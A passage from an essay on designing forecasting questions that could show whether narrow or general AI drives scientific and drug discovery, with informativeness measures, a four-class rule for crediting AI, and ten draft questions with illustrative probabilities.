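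These examples suggest that people underestimate how fast AI improves at tasks a computer can mark and overestimate how much it helps in a laboratory, though there are too few examples to be sure. Anyone who asked only about benchmarks would probably be too impressed by general AI, so a good set of questions also needs to include results from laboratories and patients.

The institute also made a mistake in reporting one of its questions. It originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress so far. On the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal explained why the difference matters. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. They should then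 give a probability of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, that the panel will say "rapid". The institute's question asked for a third quantity, the share of panellists who will say "rapid".

Many respondents probably didn't notice, because the question came with more than three pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. The institute corrected its report but defended asking about the panel, since a forecast about something as vague as "rapid progress" can be scored only if there is a way to decide whether it happened. titotal suggested asking people directly what they believe and adding separate questions that can be scored. The same approach would work for AI and science. Forecasters could ask people how likely it is that major benefits require general AI, even though that question may never have an agreed answer, and then ask about events that would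 change their estimates.

### How to choose questions

A useful question has an answer that people can't easily predict and that would change their minds. One way to measure this is the expected squared shift in belief:

expected squared shift = *q* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*) × (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *p* is someone's current belief, as a probability, and *q* is the chance that the event happens. Their belief becomes *p*<sub>1</sub> if the event happens and *p*<sub>0</sub> if it doesn't.

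Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 0.5 chance that major benefits require general AI, and that an event with a 0.3 chance would raise that belief to 0.8. If the event doesn't happen, the belief falls to (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.37, because the two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.5. The expected squared shift is 0.3 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.7 × 0.13<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.039, compared with 0.25 for a question that settled the matter completely. The square root of 0.039 is about 0.2, so the answer would typically move this person's belief by about 20 percentage points.

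Many real questions would score near zero. In June 2025, the drug company Roche asked forecasters how many drugs discovered with Insilico Medicine's AI would enter US-registered Phase III trials by the end of September. Good Judgment Open's *As of 30 September 2025, how many novel drug candidates* (2025) shows that the crowd's final forecast gave a 95% chance that none would, and none did. Suppose a drug entering Phase III would have raised our imaginary person's belief from 0.5 to 0.55. With a 5% chance of that happening, the question scores about 0.00013, roughly 1/300 of the first question's score. It may still have been useful to Roche for other reasons.

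A high likelihood ratio doesn't guarantee a good question either. If an event has a 2% chance on one view and a 0.1% chance on the other, the ratio is 20, so seeing it would be strong evidence. But it almost certainly won't happen, so for someone who starts at 50%, the expected squared shift is only about 0.002.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a related measure called value of information. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

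value of information = *H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*<sub>0</sub>), where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log<sub>2</sub> *x* − (1 − *x*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *x*)

A belief of 0.5 has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, and the question that scored 0.039 would remove about 0.12 bits. Entropy gives changes near 0% and 100% more weight than squared shifts do, so the two measures can rank questions differently, but they usually agree for people who start near the middle.

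Interviews with experts seem to be a good way to find informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about which events before 2100 would most change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight skilled forecasters rated a sample. The sampled questions due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites, but even the best question removed only about 6% of the raters' uncertainty. The interviewees also tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, although the interviewers had asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening.

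Someone could run the same interviews with people who hold the narrow-sufficiency and general-necessity views. McCaslin and colleagues also measure how much answering a question is expected to narrow a disagreement. This matters because an answer can change both people's estimates without bringing them closer. If one person thinks there is a 20% chance that general AI is needed and another thinks there is an 80% chance, a result that raises both estimates by ten points still leaves them 60 points apart.

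AI could reduce the effort this process takes, but the models tested so far aren't very good at it. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to propose events that would change people's expectations about 293 larger questions, then checked how far prices on a prediction market moved when those events were decided. Three leading models from early 2026 did only slightly better than a baseline that picked moments at random, and the weaker models did no better than chance. More capable models scored higher, so later ones may be more useful.

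### A rule for classing the AI

Each question also needs a rule for deciding what kind of AI deserves the credit. The rule proposed here looks at the step that produced the successful idea. For a drug, that means choosing the target and the molecule. For a proof, it means finding the main argument. Three independent specialists would examine dated records of that step and put the result into one of four classes:

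- **Specialised:** every AI system that shaped the idea was built for one kind of task. General-purpose models may have edited text or fixed code, but they didn't propose or select anything important.
- **Directed:** a general-purpose model proposed or selected part of the idea, while people steered the work and approved each round.
- **Autonomous:** people set the goal, and an agent then chose the hypotheses and tests until it had a result. People may still have done the bench work, paid for it and blocked unsafe steps.
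- **Undetermined:** the records are missing or contradict one another.

The rule separates a model's breadth from its autonomy. A success under human direction suggests that a broad model was useful, which Aguirre could accept, while an autonomous success better fits Amodei's idea of a virtual biologist.

It's worth trying such a rule on past cases before using it on future ones:

| Result | Class | Reason |
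|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein structures | Specialised | The system was built to predict molecular structures |
| Zasocitinib | Specialised | Machine learning and physics simulations helped to choose the compound by 2020 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Directed | Alpöge guided Claude for months |
| Claude's protein binders | Autonomous | Claude ran the design tools and chose which proteins to test |
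| ART enzyme system | Undetermined | Anthropic and Mestre disagree about how much people guided the search |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Undetermined | OpenAI and Buckmaster disagree about where the approach came from |

The protein binders show a limit of the rule. Claude depended on specialised models, and the label "autonomous" doesn't reflect their contribution. An ablation could measure how much they contributed, but few companies will run one for every discovery. Two of the six cases are undetermined, even though they are among the best-known results of 2026, so the rule will often fail to settle a case unless developers keep better records and let outsiders see them.

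### Ten draft questions

These draft questions cover discoveries, benchmarks, attribution studies and AI scientists. Questions that begin with "if" are conditional, so forecasters aren't scored on them if the condition isn't met.

1. Will the FDA approve, by 31 December 2032, a drug in the specialised class that works in a way no earlier approved drug did? The source is the FDA's list of new drugs, and five pharmacologists decide whether the mechanism is new.
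2. Among drug candidates that companies chose before 2023, will those designed with specialised AI have a Phase II success rate at least ten percentage points higher than matched candidates without AI? The source is trial registries up to 31 December 2031, using a list of drugs fixed by June 2027. Each group needs at least 40 results.
3. If a neutral organiser runs a sealed test on 500 drug candidates, will a system in the specialised class identify at least 25% more of those that harm the liver than toxicologists do with standard laboratory tests, for the same number of false alarms? The source is the organiser's report, due by 31 December 2033.
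4. Will a system that an agent designed and trained rank first in any category of the 2028 CASP contest? The source is the assessors' rankings, published by 30 June 2029. The agent's records must put its work in the autonomous class.
5. If a study randomly assigns at least 100 research problems to teams with specialised tools or to teams that also have an autonomous agent, will the teams with the agent make at least 1.5 times as many findings? Only findings that an outside laboratory confirms count. The source is the first such study published by 31 December 2031.
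6. If the agent improves results in that study, and a third group of teams has a general-purpose model that only answers questions, will the third group achieve at least 80% of the agent's improvement? The source and deadline are the same, and the organisers check that the third group's work belongs in the directed class.
7. Will laboratories' tests of small molecules on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rise by at least 20% relative to tests on other proteins, between 2021 and the end of 2030? The source is an update of Hill and Stein's analysis, published by 31 December 2031. AlphaFold puts the question in the specialised class.
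8. Will a second laboratory confirm, by 31 December 2028, a function for the ART enzyme system that an agent in the autonomous class was the first to propose? The sources are the published papers and the agent's session records.
9. If a neutral body runs a test with at least 75 sealed discoveries by 31 December 2030, will an agent in the autonomous class solve at least 1.5 times as many as experts with specialised tools? The source is the organisers' report.
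10. If a majority of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has not agreed by 31 December 2035 that general AI exists, will the FDA approve an average of at least 75 new drugs a year from 2033 to 2035? The source is the FDA's list. Specialists would also class each drug, because general-purpose models that fall short of general AI may have helped with some of them.

The last question uses the definition of general AI from the panel's spring 2026 survey. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Together, these imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, although the experts answered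 before AI's biggest mathematical results. The question's condition, that general AI has not arrived, will therefore probably be met, and the question will then test whether medicine can speed up without it. A second question could set the same target for the five years after the panel declares that general AI has arrived.

To estimate how useful each question is, we need the probability of a "yes" on each view. For someone who starts at 50%, the expected squared shift is then:

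(*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup> ÷ (16 × *q* × (1 − *q*)), where *q* = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2

Here *a* and *b* are the probabilities of a "yes" under the two views. All the probabilities in this table are illustrative guesses. The last column multiplies the expected squared shift by the chance that the question can be answered, since a cancelled question produces no shift.

| Question | "Yes" if narrow AI is enough | "Yes" if general AI is needed | Expected squared shift | Chance of an answer | Discounted shift |
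|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drug with a new mechanism | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 95% | 0.010 |
| 2. Drugs chosen before 2023 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.010 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 3. Liver toxicity | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.020 | 20% | 0.004 |
| 4. Agent wins at CASP | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.006 | 90% | 0.005 |
| 5. Teams with an agent | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.042 | 20% | 0.008 |
| 6. Model that only answers questions | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.031 | 10% | 0.003 |
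| 7. Tests on newly predicted proteins | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.006 | 80% | 0.005 |
| 8. Function of ART | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.012 | 90% | 0.011 |
| 9. Sealed discoveries | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.033 | 15% | 0.005 |
| 10. Drug approvals without general AI | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.008 | 75% | 0.006 |

The guesses for question 2 come from a rough calculation that other question writers could copy. Suppose specialised AI raises the true Phase II success rate from 30% to 50%. With 40 drugs in each group, there is about an 85% chance of seeing a gap of at least ten points between the groups. If AI makes no difference, a gap that large appears by chance about 20% of the time. Suppose also that the improvement has a 50% chance of being real if specialised AI is enough, and a 20% chance if general AI is needed. The probabilities of a "yes" are then about 0.53 and 0.33. The minimum of 40 drugs seems achievable but isn't certain,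 since the Boston Consulting Group counted 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials at the end of 2023 and many will never finish Phase II.

Question 4 scores low because both sides could claim the same result as support. An agent that built the best system for predicting protein structures would be impressive, but the system itself would be specialised. Question 7 would take few resources to answer and uses an existing method, but many things besides AI affect how often companies test molecules against a protein.

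The questions that would change people's minds most are among the least likely to get answers, because nobody has agreed to pay for the experiments. If a funder guaranteed the test with sealed discoveries, the test's discounted shift would rise from 0.005 to 0.033. Better wording could not raise it as much. Funders should preferably commit now, or choose among the proposed experiments by lottery. If they fund a test only once agents look impressive, forecasts for question 9 will partly reflect that choice of when to fund.

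People on each side should replace the guesses with their own numbers. They should also say what they would believe after each possible answer, as the laboratory trial's forecasters did. Before they knew the result, those forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, and how different results would change that estimate. After learning how little the models had helped, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

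The questioners should also ask supporters of the bottleneck view for their probabilities. Those supporters might, for example, give question 10 only a 5% chance of a "yes" unless trials also became faster. A "no" would then support their view more than the view that general AI is needed.

### What could still go wrong

People will argue about credit even when they accept the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the 10,000 agents that solved Navier–Stokes as autonomous, but also as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the paper's author, although the paper describes the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. The institute's requirement that the work "likely could not have been produced without the AI"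 doesn't help much, because judges would have to imagine what mathematicians would otherwise have done.

When some cases can't be classified, question writers can report a range. Suppose the FDA approves 20 drugs that involved AI, and specialists class six as specialised, four as directed or autonomous, and ten as undetermined. The true share in the specialised category could then be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Such a wide range is unsatisfying, but it is more honest than counting the ten unclear cases as evidence for either side.

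Secrecy makes this problem worse. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies don't fully disclose their research methods, yet the institute plans to identify AI-discovered drugs mainly from the companies' own accounts. Roche's question likewise required an announcement that explicitly said Insilico had used its AI. Under such rules, a company can decide whether its drug counts. Companies could deposit sealed, dated records with a neutral body when they choose a molecule, to be opened once the drug succeeds or fails. But the companies that volunteered might be unusually proud of their AI, so regulators or major funders would have to make deposits routine.

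There may also be too few events to settle much. Rentosertib alone could decide question 1. For someone who starts at 50%, a "yes" to that question would raise confidence in narrow sufficiency to about 64%, and it would take five independent results of the same strength to reach 95%. The ten questions are also not independent. Questions 5 and 6 rely on the same study, and a single breakthrough in agents could affect questions 4, 8 and 9. Repeating the same questions every two or three years would help more than inventing new ones, because people could see whether the answers were changing.

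Developers might also game the questions. A company could enter hundreds of agents in a contest that needs only one winner, or publicise the one search in fifty that worked. Organisers can prevent some of this by limiting entries and making companies register each attempt before it starts. A developer can also affect an answer unintentionally. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. If that delays a report from Clay, it could also delay the answer to the panel's question.

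Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely may have a better chance of winning if they give a more extreme number, so payments should depend on each person's accuracy, not their rank.
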